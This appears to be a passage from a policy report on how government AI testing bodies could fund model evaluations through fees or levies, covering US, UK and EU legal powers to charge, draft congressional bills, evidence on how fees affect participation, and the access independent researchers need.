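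This complaint would matter even more for an AI levy with a cap linked to profit. A developer could have a very capable model and hundreds of millions of users and still lose money. The levy would then fall on its profitable competitors. The ruling also shows that a testing body should define how to count users in the rules that create the charge.

### US drug and nuclear fees

US drug companies have paid towards the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the arrangement as a model for funding AI verification. Companies pay once when they apply for approval, and then each year for approved prescription drugs. The law divides the amount the FDA aims to raise between the two charges:

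application fee = 20% of the total ÷ expected number of full applications

yearly fee = 80% of the total ÷ expected number of products that owe it

In fiscal 2026, the FDA charged nearly $4.7 million for an application with clinical data and half as much for one without. It also charged a yearly fee of about $442,000 per product. Most of the money comes from products already on the market, so the FDA's income does not fall sharply when companies submit fewer applications.

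A similar AI charge could apply to every model on sale. If the large developers sold 50 models in total, they would owe $800,000 a year per model towards the example body's fixed cost. But developers replace models much faster than drug companies replace drugs, so the income would be less steady. Developers could also reduce what they owe by withdrawing old models or selling several versions under one name. The high application fee for drugs would be harder to copy, because drug companies cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States without approval, while AI developers can skip a voluntary test.

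The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses two charges. It bills a company by the hour for work on its own case, such as reviewing a licence application, and recovers most of its remaining costs through annual fees. For each class of licence, the calculation is roughly:

annual fee = (cost of regulating the class − hourly charges) ÷ number of licences

Every operating power reactor pays the NRC the same annual fee, which has been a little over $5 million in recent years. This works reasonably well because large reactors need broadly similar supervision and bring in large revenues. AI developers differ much more in size, so an equal fee would be a far heavier burden for some than for others. As reactors close, the remaining ones have to cover more of the NRC's shared costs, and Congress has limited how far their annual fee can rise.

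A testing body can include fixed costs in the price of a test through its hourly rate. The NRC's standard rate of $318 an hour in fiscal 2025 included a share of the agency's overheads. The example body's staff cost of $110,000 per test covers about 960 hours, or $115 an hour. Charging $318 instead would raise the price of a test from $250,000 to about $445,000, which would deter a small developer that values it at $400,000. From October 2025, the NRC offered applicants for advanced reactors a reduced rate of $148, which excludes most overheads.

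Congress also funds some of the NRC's work from taxes rather than licence holders' fees. Taxes could likewise fund the example body's tests that no developer orders, such as those of foreign open-weight models. If this work accounted for $10 million of the body's fixed cost, the levy would need to raise only $30 million, or 0.015% of the large developers' revenue. Developers would still pay $250,000 for each test they ordered. This combination would be easier to run than Ramsey pricing and less likely to collapse than a voluntary membership scheme, but the body would need a clear legal definition of revenue and the power to check companies' accounts.

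## Checking the legal power to charge

A levy on large developers' revenue may be the best way to cover the example body's fixed costs, but an agency can collect one only if its legislature has given it the power to charge. Courts can order refunds if the agency goes beyond that power. Existing US law would probably let CAISI bill a developer for a test the developer requested, but a levy would need a new statute. A June 2026 draft bill included a power broad enough for a levy, but the bills that followed dropped it.

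### Fees and taxes

A fee pays for something the payer receives, while a tax raises money whether or not the payer receives anything. If the example body charges a developer $250,000 for a test the developer ordered, that is a fee. If it collects $20 million from a company that has never ordered a test, a court may treat the charge as a tax, even if the body calls it a fee on the invoice.

The difference between a fee and a tax matters because elected legislatures control taxation. An agency that could tax an industry could expand without asking the legislature for money. British courts applied this principle to a charge on milk in the early 1920s. The government's Food Controller had let a dairy company buy milk in certain counties only if it paid him a charge of two pence a gallon. The company agreed in writing but later refused to pay. The courts sided with the company because Parliament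 had never authorised the charge. A developer's signature on a testing agreement may therefore not be enough to make a charge lawful.

Courts usually ask whether the payer requested the service, whether it benefits the payer in particular, and whether the fee is close to the cost of providing it. The *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, describes growing US interest in fees late in the twentieth century, when courts were still working out which ones the Constitution allowed.

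### The general US statute

Section 9701 of title 31 of the US Code lets the head of any agency set charges by regulation. It also states Congress's view that government services should be "self-sustaining to the extent possible" (quoted in NASA's *Charges for Use of Government Services*). Each charge must be fair and take account of the cost to the government, the value to the recipient, the public interest and other relevant facts, according to FindLaw's *Fees and charges for Government services and things of value*.

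The Supreme Court narrowed this seemingly broad wording in two 1974 cases. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Federal Communications Commission had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. The Court held that a fee under the statute should reflect the value of the service to the recipient. If agencies could also set fees according to the public interest, they would be making the kind of choice that belongs to Congress when it taxes.

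The second case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, involved charges more like an AI levy. The commission had spread its costs over electricity and gas companies through yearly charges based on their sales. The Court rejected the charges because they covered a whole industry without identifying a particular service for each company. A charge of 0.02% of AI developers' revenue would have the same weakness.

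Later rulings gave agencies broader power to charge fees. In 1979, a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charge companies the full cost of reviewing their licence applications, even though the reviews also benefited the public and the companies could not avoid them. An agency could therefore charge a developer for a compulsory AI test under the general statute, provided it was testing that developer's own model.

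In Circular A-25, the White House budget office tells agencies how to apply the statute. Agencies should charge an identifiable recipient for a special benefit beyond what the general public receives. The circular's examples include a licence, a service that raises public confidence in a business, and work done at the recipient's request. Agencies should not charge when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly helps the public.

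Under the circular, the normal price for a service that only a government can provide is its full cost, including overheads and a share of research and standard-setting. This conflicts with the economic case for charging the marginal cost. Suppose $10 million of the example body's fixed cost pays for tests that no developer orders. Excluding that amount leaves $30 million of fixed cost and $10 million of marginal cost for 40 tests, or $1 million a test. That would be the starting price under the circular, and the body would need an approved exception to charge the marginal cost of $250,000.

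Section 9701 also does not let the agency keep the fees it collects. Another federal law requires agencies to deposit receipts in the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise, so an agency that charges for every test could still lack the money to pay its testers.

### NIST's own power to charge

NIST has a more useful power of its own under section 275a of title 15. The Secretary of Commerce must charge for services that NIST performs for outsiders, unless waiving the charge would best serve the government's interest. The charge may be based on "fixed prices or costs", according to Counsel Stack's *Service charges*. Justia's *Service charges* (2023) shows that the money can go back to the budget that paid for the work, and that the Secretary can ask for payment in advance.

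NIST therefore charges by default, although it has tested AI models and face recognition software without stating a fee. It may regard free testing as a justified waiver, or it may think these tests fall outside the services the law describes. The law was written for companies that need standards and measuring instruments. It arguably also covers an AI developer that wants its model measured against a government test suite, but the question does not seem to have reached a court.

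A neighbouring provision could limit discounts. According to CustomsMobile's *Cost recovery authority*, fees for calibration, reference materials and "other comparable services" must reach a minimum level of cost recovery, and NIST must return any excess to the Treasury. If an AI test counts as comparable to a calibration, a $250,000 fee might be too low. NIST's regulations, published on eCFR, already base fees for unusual measurements on the actual cost of the work, and a custom AI test is more like an unusual measurement than a routine calibration.

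CAISI could also take money through the research agreements it already signs. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory may accept funds from its partner but may not pay the partner. This suits a joint project such as building a new test suite. It is a poor basis for a standard price list, because each agreement is negotiated separately and is supposed to involve research.

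### Whether a national-security test is a service to the developer

A developer that asks CAISI to attack its unreleased model and receives a private report of flaws to fix seems to receive a chargeable benefit. It requested the work, the work concerns its own product, and it learns something its competitors do not. The public gains too, but agencies have charged for nuclear licence reviews and bank examinations, which also benefit the public.

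The developer could reply that the government wanted the test for its own purposes. The agencies receive information about weapons and cyberattacks, while the developer may get no public result to show customers. This argument is stronger when CAISI tests a model after release to brief other agencies and tells the developer little, and strongest for the test of DeepSeek's model, which the company never requested.

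CAISI could sensibly charge developers for the report, the retesting of fixes and any extra work they order, and pay for its briefings to other agencies from its own budget. It should record what each developer requested and received, because a court would look for both.

Applied to the example body, existing US law would probably treat the main options like this:

| Charge | Likely legal basis | Main difficulty |
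|---|---|---|
| $250,000 for a requested test | NIST's own power, with a waiver of the remaining cost | The minimum for calibration-like services may apply |
| $1 million for a requested test | NIST's own power or section 9701 | The body has to justify its share of fixed costs |
| $1.85 million for large developers and $250,000 for small ones | Doubtful | Large developers would pay more than their tests cost |
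| 0.02% of large developers' revenue | None | The charge is not tied to a service |
| A bill for testing a model without the developer's request | Doubtful at best | The main beneficiary is the government |

### The fee clause in the June 2026 draft

Congress can remove most of these difficulties by passing a law that grants a broader power to charge. In 1989, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline companies for safety regulation, even though the payments might count as taxes. In 2025, it upheld a law that requires telephone companies to contribute to a universal service fund but sets no dollar limit. The Court found that Congress had given the regulator enough guidance by tying the contributions to what the programme needed.

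Section 102 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have let CAISI's director charge "reasonable fees" to independent verification organisations (IVOs) and large frontier developers. IVOs would be private evaluators that CAISI licensed to audit developers. Large frontier developers were those that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

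The fees could recover the cost of nearly everything CAISI did under the act, including licensing IVOs, testing American and foreign models, writing standards and attending international meetings. A developer could therefore have owed fees without ordering a test. The director had to set the fees by regulation, with public notice and a chance to comment, and they could not exceed CAISI's costs. The income would go into a separate Treasury fund that CAISI could spend without waiting for Congress to appropriate it, and unspent money would carry over to the next year.

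Many users of CAISI's work would have paid nothing, because the clause did not mention smaller developers, university researchers, businesses that use AI or federal agencies that want advice on buying it. It covered IVOs only once they were licensed, so a failed applicant would not have paid for the review of its application. Large foreign developers seem to have been liable, since the definition did not depend on nationality, but collecting from them would have been hard.

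The June draft let the director decide how to divide the costs. It did not say how much IVOs should pay, or whether to divide the developers' share equally, by revenue or on another basis. This flexibility would have helped a new programme, but it could also have led to years of argument. Setting the method by regulation would at least have avoided the mistake that led to the annulment of the European Commission's fee decisions against Meta and TikTok.

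The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal 2027 through 2029, but it did not provide for lower fees when Congress appropriated money. Suppose the example body's work costs $50 million a year and taxpayers provide $30 million. Fees should then raise the other $20 million. Read literally, the draft would have let the body charge the full $50 million in fees, giving it up to $80 million in total. A court might have read the word "recover" more strictly, but a better clause would limit fees to costs that appropriations have not covered.

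The spending rule had a smaller gap. CAISI could charge fees to cover the cost of handling developers' reports of safety incidents, but it could spend fees only on listed duties, which did not clearly include that work.

The whole section would have expired three years after enactment. CAISI would have needed about five months to open and appoint a director, and a fee regulation could easily have taken another year. That would have left about a year and a half to collect fees, too little time for a testing body to fund permanent facilities from them.

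The draft required the Secretary of Commerce to set up CAISI but did not place it inside NIST. If the centre had moved out of NIST, it might have lost NIST's power to charge and had only the general statute as a basis for billing smaller developers that requested tests.

Section 402 of the draft dealt with payments between agencies. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have directed the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation to set up testbeds where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. Agencies using the Energy Department's resources would have reimbursed it, unless the department waived the charge. These reimbursements would have moved existing federal money to the Energy Department without raising any from developers.

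### What the later bills kept

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. None of the 11 bills contains the fee clause in its original form.

| Text | Who would pay | What fees would cover | Yearly sum authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed IVOs and large frontier developers | Nearly all of CAISI's costs | $100 million |
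| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Nobody | Nothing | $20 million |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Large frontier developers | Registration only | None stated |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the centre into law as part of NIST for five years. The bill would require the director to set up voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified testing, but it contains no fee clause and gives the director no power to make regulations. Because the centre would stay in NIST, the Secretary could probably still use section 275a to charge for requested tests. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

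The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which took over the draft's safety rules, has a much narrower fee. Large frontier developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, disclose their main owners and renew the registration every year. The Under Secretary would have to charge them enough to cover the cost of running the register. A company that failed to pay could owe $10,000 for each day of delay.

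If the register cost $1 million a year and 10 companies had to join it, each would pay about $100,000. The fee could not pay for model tests, for licensing IVOs or for reading the reports IVOs would submit at least every six months. The bill does not say that the Under Secretary may keep the money, so it would probably go to the Treasury. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed IVO, so most of the industry's spending on testing would go to private evaluators. Government testers would still depend on appropriations.

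The FRONTIER Act also changes which developers count as large. A developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. This would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which the June draft's revenue test would have missed, but not a company with high revenue from other products that spends less than $1 billion on AI.

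The sponsors may have had a procedural reason for shrinking the fee. House rules reserve tax measures for the Ways and Means Committee, and a broad charge on an industry can look like a tax. A fee that covers only the cost of a register is less likely to be challenged as one.

Another of the bills, the CREATE AI Act, would give researchers shared access to computers and data. The House Science Committee says it approved the bill 29 to 0. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, fees could vary by type of user, and the bill would require a free tier funded by appropriations, with further use charged at cost. Congress could use the same structure for a testing service, where a researcher might get a fixed allowance of tokens and staff time before paying.

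None of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, Trahan was rewriting the act by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte. The roundup describes changes concerning state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, but it doesn't mention a wider fee.

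Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress starts in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A testing body should not include income from these bills in its 2027 budget. But the new majority will probably write its own version, and supporters of fees could offer it the June clause with its gaps fixed.

### Britain's full-cost rule

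The UK Treasury's handbook *Managing Public Money* says public bodies should generally charge the full cost of a service. Full cost includes overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital, so the example body would start from roughly its average cost of $1.25 million, minus the cost of any work outside the service. The handbook calls for a commercial price when a service competes with private suppliers.

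Ministers can charge less than cost, but they need the Treasury's agreement and a clear reason for the subsidy. They can also charge more than cost, but this usually needs legislation, because the excess works like a tax. The handbook treats a cross-subsidy as a mixture of the two. If large developers paid $1.85 million and small ones $250,000 for the same test, the total might match the body's costs, but large developers would be paying more than cost and small ones less. A British testing body would need approval for that tariff even though it made no profit.

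The body would also need permission to keep the fees. Without that permission, the fees go to the government's central account, as they do in the United States.

AISI is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. It is unclear whether it could charge for voluntary tests. In 1991, the House of Lords ruled that a London council could not charge property developers £25 for advice before they applied for planning permission. The council didn't have to give the advice and developers didn't have to seek it, but Parliament had given the council no power to charge for it. Government departments have wider powers than councils, so AISI might be able to sell an optional service by contract. A compulsory charge would need an Act of Parliament, like the one that lets Ofcom collect online safety fees.

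### Charges under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's provisions on fees mostly protect small firms. An approved outside assessor, called a notified body, must check some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, before they go on sale. Assessors must reduce their fees in proportion to a small provider's size and market. The act does not set a percentage or specify who covers the difference, so a private assessor has to recover it from larger customers or accept a lower profit.

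Small firms also get free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. National authorities may fairly and proportionately recover exceptional costs. An authority could therefore give a small developer free advice but charge it for an unusually expensive computing run. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended some of the act's concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones.

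In its November 2025 proposal for the amendments, the Commission suggested charging a fee to assess certain high-risk systems before they went on sale. This work is separate from evaluating general-purpose models. The Commission would assess a system when the same company had built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, and the applicant would pay. If the Commission handed the work to a notified body, the company would pay that body directly. Negotiators changed parts of the proposal before adopting it, so a developer should check the final wording before budgeting for this fee.

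Even as proposed, the charge would not pay for the AI Office to investigate dangerous capabilities in a frontier model. That work would still depend on the EU budget unless the EU created a levy like the one for large online platforms.

### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, comes closer to imposing a levy than the FRONTIER Act does. As amended in 2026, it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and appears to let the department recover the office's costs from large frontier developers. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers this way. The office would mainly collect disclosures and enforce the law, so developers would not receive testing in return for their payments.

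California's SB 813 proposes state-approved private verifiers. In its 2025 form, the bill would have required the attorney general to charge approved verifiers and applicants enough to offset the scheme's reasonable costs. Developers would have paid the verifiers rather than the state.

The limit to reasonable costs is meant to keep a fee from counting as a tax. California's constitution treats most new state charges as taxes, which need two-thirds of the votes in each house of the legislature. It exempts charges for the reasonable cost of a service to the payer and for licensing, inspections and audits. A fee for reviewing a verifier's application fits the second exemption, but a charge on all AI developers to fund public test suites might not.

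Federal law could override both schemes. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, including any audit-related registration. New York could lose the rules its charges pay for, and demand for California's verifiers could disappear. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. That would give state fees a better chance of surviving.

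## How fees change who takes part

No published study seems to measure how fees affect participation in government AI testing. The American and British bodies state no fee for a test, so researchers have had no price change to study. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates an evaluator that collects submission fees, but its subject is the evaluator's independence.

The evidence therefore has to come from similar cases, such as patent offices, satellite images, research mice and social media data. It suggests that a fee deters few established companies but can shut out researchers with little money, so some research questions may not get studied.

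### How companies respond to a fee

Patent offices are a useful comparison because companies pay to have their work examined. *The role of fees in patent systems* (de Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2010) reviews studies of how applicants respond to fees and concludes that demand for patents has an elasticity below 1, so demand falls by a smaller percentage than fees rise.

| Fee studied | What happened | Elasticity |
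|---|---|---|
| British patent fee, cut from £25 to £4 after an 1883 reform | Patents granted rose by roughly 150% | 0.66 |
| US charge for each claim beyond 20, raised from $18 to $50 in 2004 | Claims per application fell from about 28 to 23 | 0.20 |
| Fees in a range of countries, compared for 2003 | Countries with higher fees had fewer applications | About 0.50 |
| Fees at the US, Japanese and European offices over 26 years | Applications fell slightly at first and more later | 0.06–0.12 at first, about 0.30 in the long run |

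The 2004 change shows that companies can respond to a fee by seeking to protect fewer features, known as claims, in each patent application. If a testing body charged separately for cyber, chemical and biological tests, some developers might skip one and still appear in the records as tested.

The long-run effect at the three large offices was more than twice the initial one. A testing body that measured only the first year after introducing a fee could therefore miss most of the fee's effect.

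Low prices can also attract weak applications. Most of the extra patents that British inventors took out after 1883 had little value, judging by how few the owners later renewed.

The Ramsey pricing example assumed an elasticity of 0.2 for large developers, which is within the range for patents, and 1.5 for small developers, a figure for which the review offers no support. De Rassenfosse and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie say that researchers still need to find out whether small companies respond more to fees than large ones do.

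Patent studies are a limited guide to AI testing for two other reasons. A company that wants a patent must use a patent office, while a developer can skip a voluntary test or hire a private evaluator. Most of the studies also concern changes to an existing fee. The percentage increase from zero to $250,000 is undefined, so an elasticity cannot predict how many developers the first fee would deter.

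The FDA also charges medical device makers fees and offers reductions to small firms, but no study seems to measure whether the fees or waivers change how many small firms take part. The closest one, Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act*, examines whether the fees shortened the FDA's review times.

The FDA's waiver of its registration fee also excludes newcomers. According to FDA's *Reduced or Waived Medical Device User Fees*, a firm must have sales of $1 million or less, show that the fee would cause financial hardship, and prove that it paid the fee in an earlier year. The waiver can help a small firm stay registered, but the firm must still pay its first fee. An AI testing body that copied this rule would offer no waiver to a new research group.

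### Newcomers and new questions

Studies of scientific data and materials show more about who gains from cheaper access. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines Landsat, an American satellite programme that has imaged the Earth since 1972. A private company took over the programme in 1985, charged $4,400 per image and banned buyers from sharing images. In 1995, the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so the minimum cost of its data fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of the images.

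Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 Landsat publications from 1975 to 2005 and identified the places each one studied. They compared places that already had many clear images in 1985 with places where clouds or technical faults had left few, because easier access should help research more where there are more images to use. Counting publications before and after 1995 would not have isolated the effect of access, since science was growing anyway.

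Publications tripled after 1995 for places with many images, relative to places with few. Highly cited publications rose sixfold, though they were very rare to begin with. Most of the growth came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from countries that were not high-income.

The newcomers also studied more new places and topics. Papers whose authors had not used Landsat in the commercial period introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for papers by earlier users. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each was still 15% more likely to cover a new place. Their papers also introduced more new terms, an average of 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. One group of these terms concerned a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China.

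The evidence on places and topics is weaker than the evidence on publication counts because this part of the study had no control group. The study also can't separate the effect of the 43% price cut from the effect of free sharing. Landsat images became completely free in 2008. NASA's *Landsat Science Team Members Support the Free and Open Landsat Data Policy* reports that use then grew 20-fold and publications four-fold. There was no control group for those figures either, and they come from scientists arguing to keep the images free.

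A study of laboratory mice compares both the amount and the variety of research against a control group. DuPont, a chemicals company, controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. It required costly licences and claimed a share of later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to let academic researchers use the mice under a simple, free licence.

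*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations up to 2006 for 2,171 papers that had each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of these papers. Citations served as a measure of use because scientists usually cite the original paper when they use a mouse.

Citations to the 130 papers rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations by senior authors who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38%, while those by earlier users rose by 13%, which could be chance. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for Onco mice. Researchers had found Cre-lox mice very hard to obtain, but many already used Onco mice informally.

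Aghion's *Économie de la science* (2016), a set of lecture slides on the study, reports that the number of new keywords in the citing papers rose by 26%, while the number of old ones did not change significantly. However, the finding about newcomers is weaker under a stricter check in the slides, which allows for the possibility that citations to the 130 papers were already on a different trend. The immediate increase in citations then shrinks to 12% for new authors and 3% for old ones, neither significant, and citations by both groups grow about 5% a year faster than before. The evidence that the agreements increased research is therefore stronger than the evidence that they shifted it towards newcomers.

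Free access could also have reduced the reward for creating new mice, but the published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) found that it did not reduce the number created.

### Researchers who lost access to X

In February 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, told researchers that it would end free academic access to its API. One free tool had supplied data on about 10 million tweets a month, according to a Reuters report by Sheila Dang. The new service for large users cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab.

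That September, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access to data, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) reports that more than 100 of their projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. According to conference notes on snurb.info, which seem to describe the same survey, about 60% of projects were affected, and many cancellations came after X announced its prices.

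These reports are good evidence that the change stopped some research, because researchers know whether they cancelled a project, but they don't reliably measure how much. People who had lost a project had more reason to answer the survey, and there was no comparison group. A project that moved to another platform also counts the same as one that ended. Price was not the only cause, since most respondents feared that X would sue them. An earlier questionnaire gave only a forecast, listing over 250 projects at risk.

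Opinions about fees are an unreliable guide to how fees affect participation. In a survey covered by the patent review, 40% of large Belgian firms said patent fees were too high, but those firms did not hold significantly fewer patents than the others. A testing body should therefore give more weight to a developer that withdraws its request than to one that complains about the fee.

Making access free doesn't always solve the problem either. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to some data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) examines how platforms provide this data and draws on interviews with 19 researchers, who described significant difficulties. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common the difficulties are, but they suggest a fee waiver could fail if applying is too hard.

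### What carries over to AI testing

A $250,000 test costs a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue less than 0.001% of that revenue. The patent evidence suggests that a fee of this size would put off few large developers. How small developers would respond is harder to predict. The example body lost all 15 of its small developers at the average-cost price, but that result came from an assumption about what they would pay.

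The price of tokens can limit university researchers even if the testing body charges nothing. Suppose a university group has $50,000 a year for computing and wants to put its own chemistry questions to five commercial models. If the tokens cost $20,000 per model, about the cost of one of Epoch AI's benchmark runs, testing all five would cost $100,000, and the group could afford to test only two.

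Gundlach and colleagues warn that rising test costs can burden small academic groups, especially if a study covers many models or several benchmarks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) also describes high computing costs as a barrier that widens the gap between universities and companies. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures how many groups have dropped a project because of cost.

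Once a satellite has taken a Landsat image, another scientist can use a copy at almost no cost. But tokens are used up each time someone puts a question to a model, so waiving fees for 20 groups costs about 20 times as much as waiving them for one. The closest equivalent to sharing an image is sharing a model's recorded answers. This is cheap and lets other researchers check or reanalyse a test, but not ask the model anything new.

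The difference between Cre-lox and Onco mice may also apply to AI models. Many researchers can already use the public version of a model, much as they could use Onco mice informally, but few can use a version without safeguards. If AI follows the same pattern, access to that version would increase research more than a discount on the public version, although it would carry more risk.

Fees for developers mainly affect which models are tested, because the testing body usually chooses the questions. Researchers bring their own tests, so charging them can affect which questions anyone asks. If a fee deters four developers whose chatbots all run on the same underlying model, there are four fewer tests, but the public may learn almost as much as before. If token costs stop the only group studying whether models give dangerous medical advice in Swahili, there is only one fewer test, but nobody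 studies the question.

Newcomers may also have little say over the questions even after they get access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint international test of AI agents. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing but did not lead any part of the test or decide how to score the results. A count of participants would have included Kenya without showing how much influence it had.

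### A trial of fee waivers

A testing body could measure the effect of price by waiving fees for a random selection of eligible groups. Suppose it lists 200 university groups and small developers that could run a useful test, and offers 100 of them $20,000 each in tokens. The other 100 can use the same service but have to buy their own tokens.

If 25 groups take part with the offer and 10 without it, the waiver has raised participation by an estimated 15 percentage points. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly be about 5 to 25 points. The tokens would cost the body $500,000, or about $33,000 for each of the 15 extra groups, since about 10 of the 25 would have taken part anyway.

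A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. The body would need nearly 700 groups with the offer and nearly 700 without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. There may not be that many eligible groups.

The body should offer fee waivers before anyone applies, so that it can see how they affect groups that would otherwise be put off by the price. If it has too little money for everyone, it could instead hold a lottery among applicants, which is simpler and seems fair, but it would then learn only whether waivers help applicants finish their tests.

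To measure the effect on questions, the body could separate new from old, as the mouse study did. It would record whether each group had worked with it before, and whether the group's test covered a danger, language or type of system that existing suites left out. Experts who did not know which groups had received waivers could judge whether each test covered something new, and count the serious flaws it found that earlier tests had missed. If 12 of the 15 extra groups only repeated existing tests, the body could save money by publishing recorded answers and keeping the free tokens for new questions.

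A trial could also separate the effect of price from that of other barriers, which the Landsat and X examples do not. The body could divide the 200 groups into four sets of 50. One set would get tokens, another a promise from developers not to sue over the research, a third both, and the last neither. The body could still compare the 100 groups with tokens to the 100 without, and do the same for the legal promise.

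If the body does not want to refuse half the groups, it could give everyone a waiver but stagger the start dates. A third of the groups, chosen at random, might start in January, another third in July and the rest the following January. The body could then compare groups that have the waiver with groups still waiting for it. It should not announce the later dates, because groups might postpone work they would otherwise have paid for, which would make the waiver look more effective than it is.

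Random waivers would reveal little about the five large developers, because one company's change of plans could outweigh the effect of the fee. For them, the body could compare its records from before and after it introduces a fee. The records should include the number of tests each developer requests, the dangers each test covers and any requests withdrawn after the developer sees the price. The body has to start keeping these records while testing is still free.

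## Setting terms for researchers and small developers

Even if a testing body stops charging researchers, few of them may be able to use the offer, because any one of several other requirements can stop a project. Suppose a university chemist wants to ask five commercial models her own questions about nerve agents. Even with free tokens, she needs the developers' permission, because their terms of use may ban such questions. To measure what the models know, she also needs versions without safeguards. She may have to pass a security check, and she needs the right to publish what she finds.

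### What researchers need besides a low price

Researchers first need permission to test, because a company can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or non-profits decide which accounts qualify.

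The evidence for this proposal came partly from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who described researchers choosing milder subjects or waiting to see what happened to others. These accounts make the problem believable but give little indication of its size.

Since then, some companies have given a few evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This does not help a chemist with an ordinary account. OpenAI also gives outside researchers free credits, but they must still follow its usage policies.

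A testing body cannot waive a company's terms, but it can negotiate for everyone at once. If 200 groups each asked five developers for permission, they would send 1,000 requests. The body could instead sign five agreements that cover every project it approves.

Researchers also need enough access to the model to answer their question. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They wrote it with funding from Google and advice from 39 experts.

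- With black-box access, the researcher asks questions and reads the answers. This is enough to study whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Swahili.
- Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as how likely it was to choose each word, and may let the researcher train it further. A study of whether extra training removes the safeguards would need this.
- White-box access opens up everything, including the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A researcher might need it to find out why a model misbehaves.

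Deeper access gives better evidence but makes theft and misuse easier. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. They rate asking the model questions as among the least risky overall, but still a high risk for finding ways around safeguards. These ratings are expert judgements and may change with the setting. They cover only private evaluators of closed models, so a government body would have to adapt them.

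Free credits from companies do not usually give the chemist the access she needs. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says its credits work on publicly available models, and Anthropic excludes non-public and experimental models from its programme. The chemist could therefore receive thousands of free answers that are all refusals. She might not know where a refusal came from, which Longpre and colleagues point out could be a filter on her question, the model itself or the app around it.

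The number of tokens matters too. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of credits, but Epoch AI spent $20,000 on one benchmark run. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample application from a public data service that needed 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month. At the prices given, $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this would cost $1,375 a month, or $16,500 a year. Developers may also limit how many requests an account can send per minute, so a large test can run slowly even when the tokens are free.

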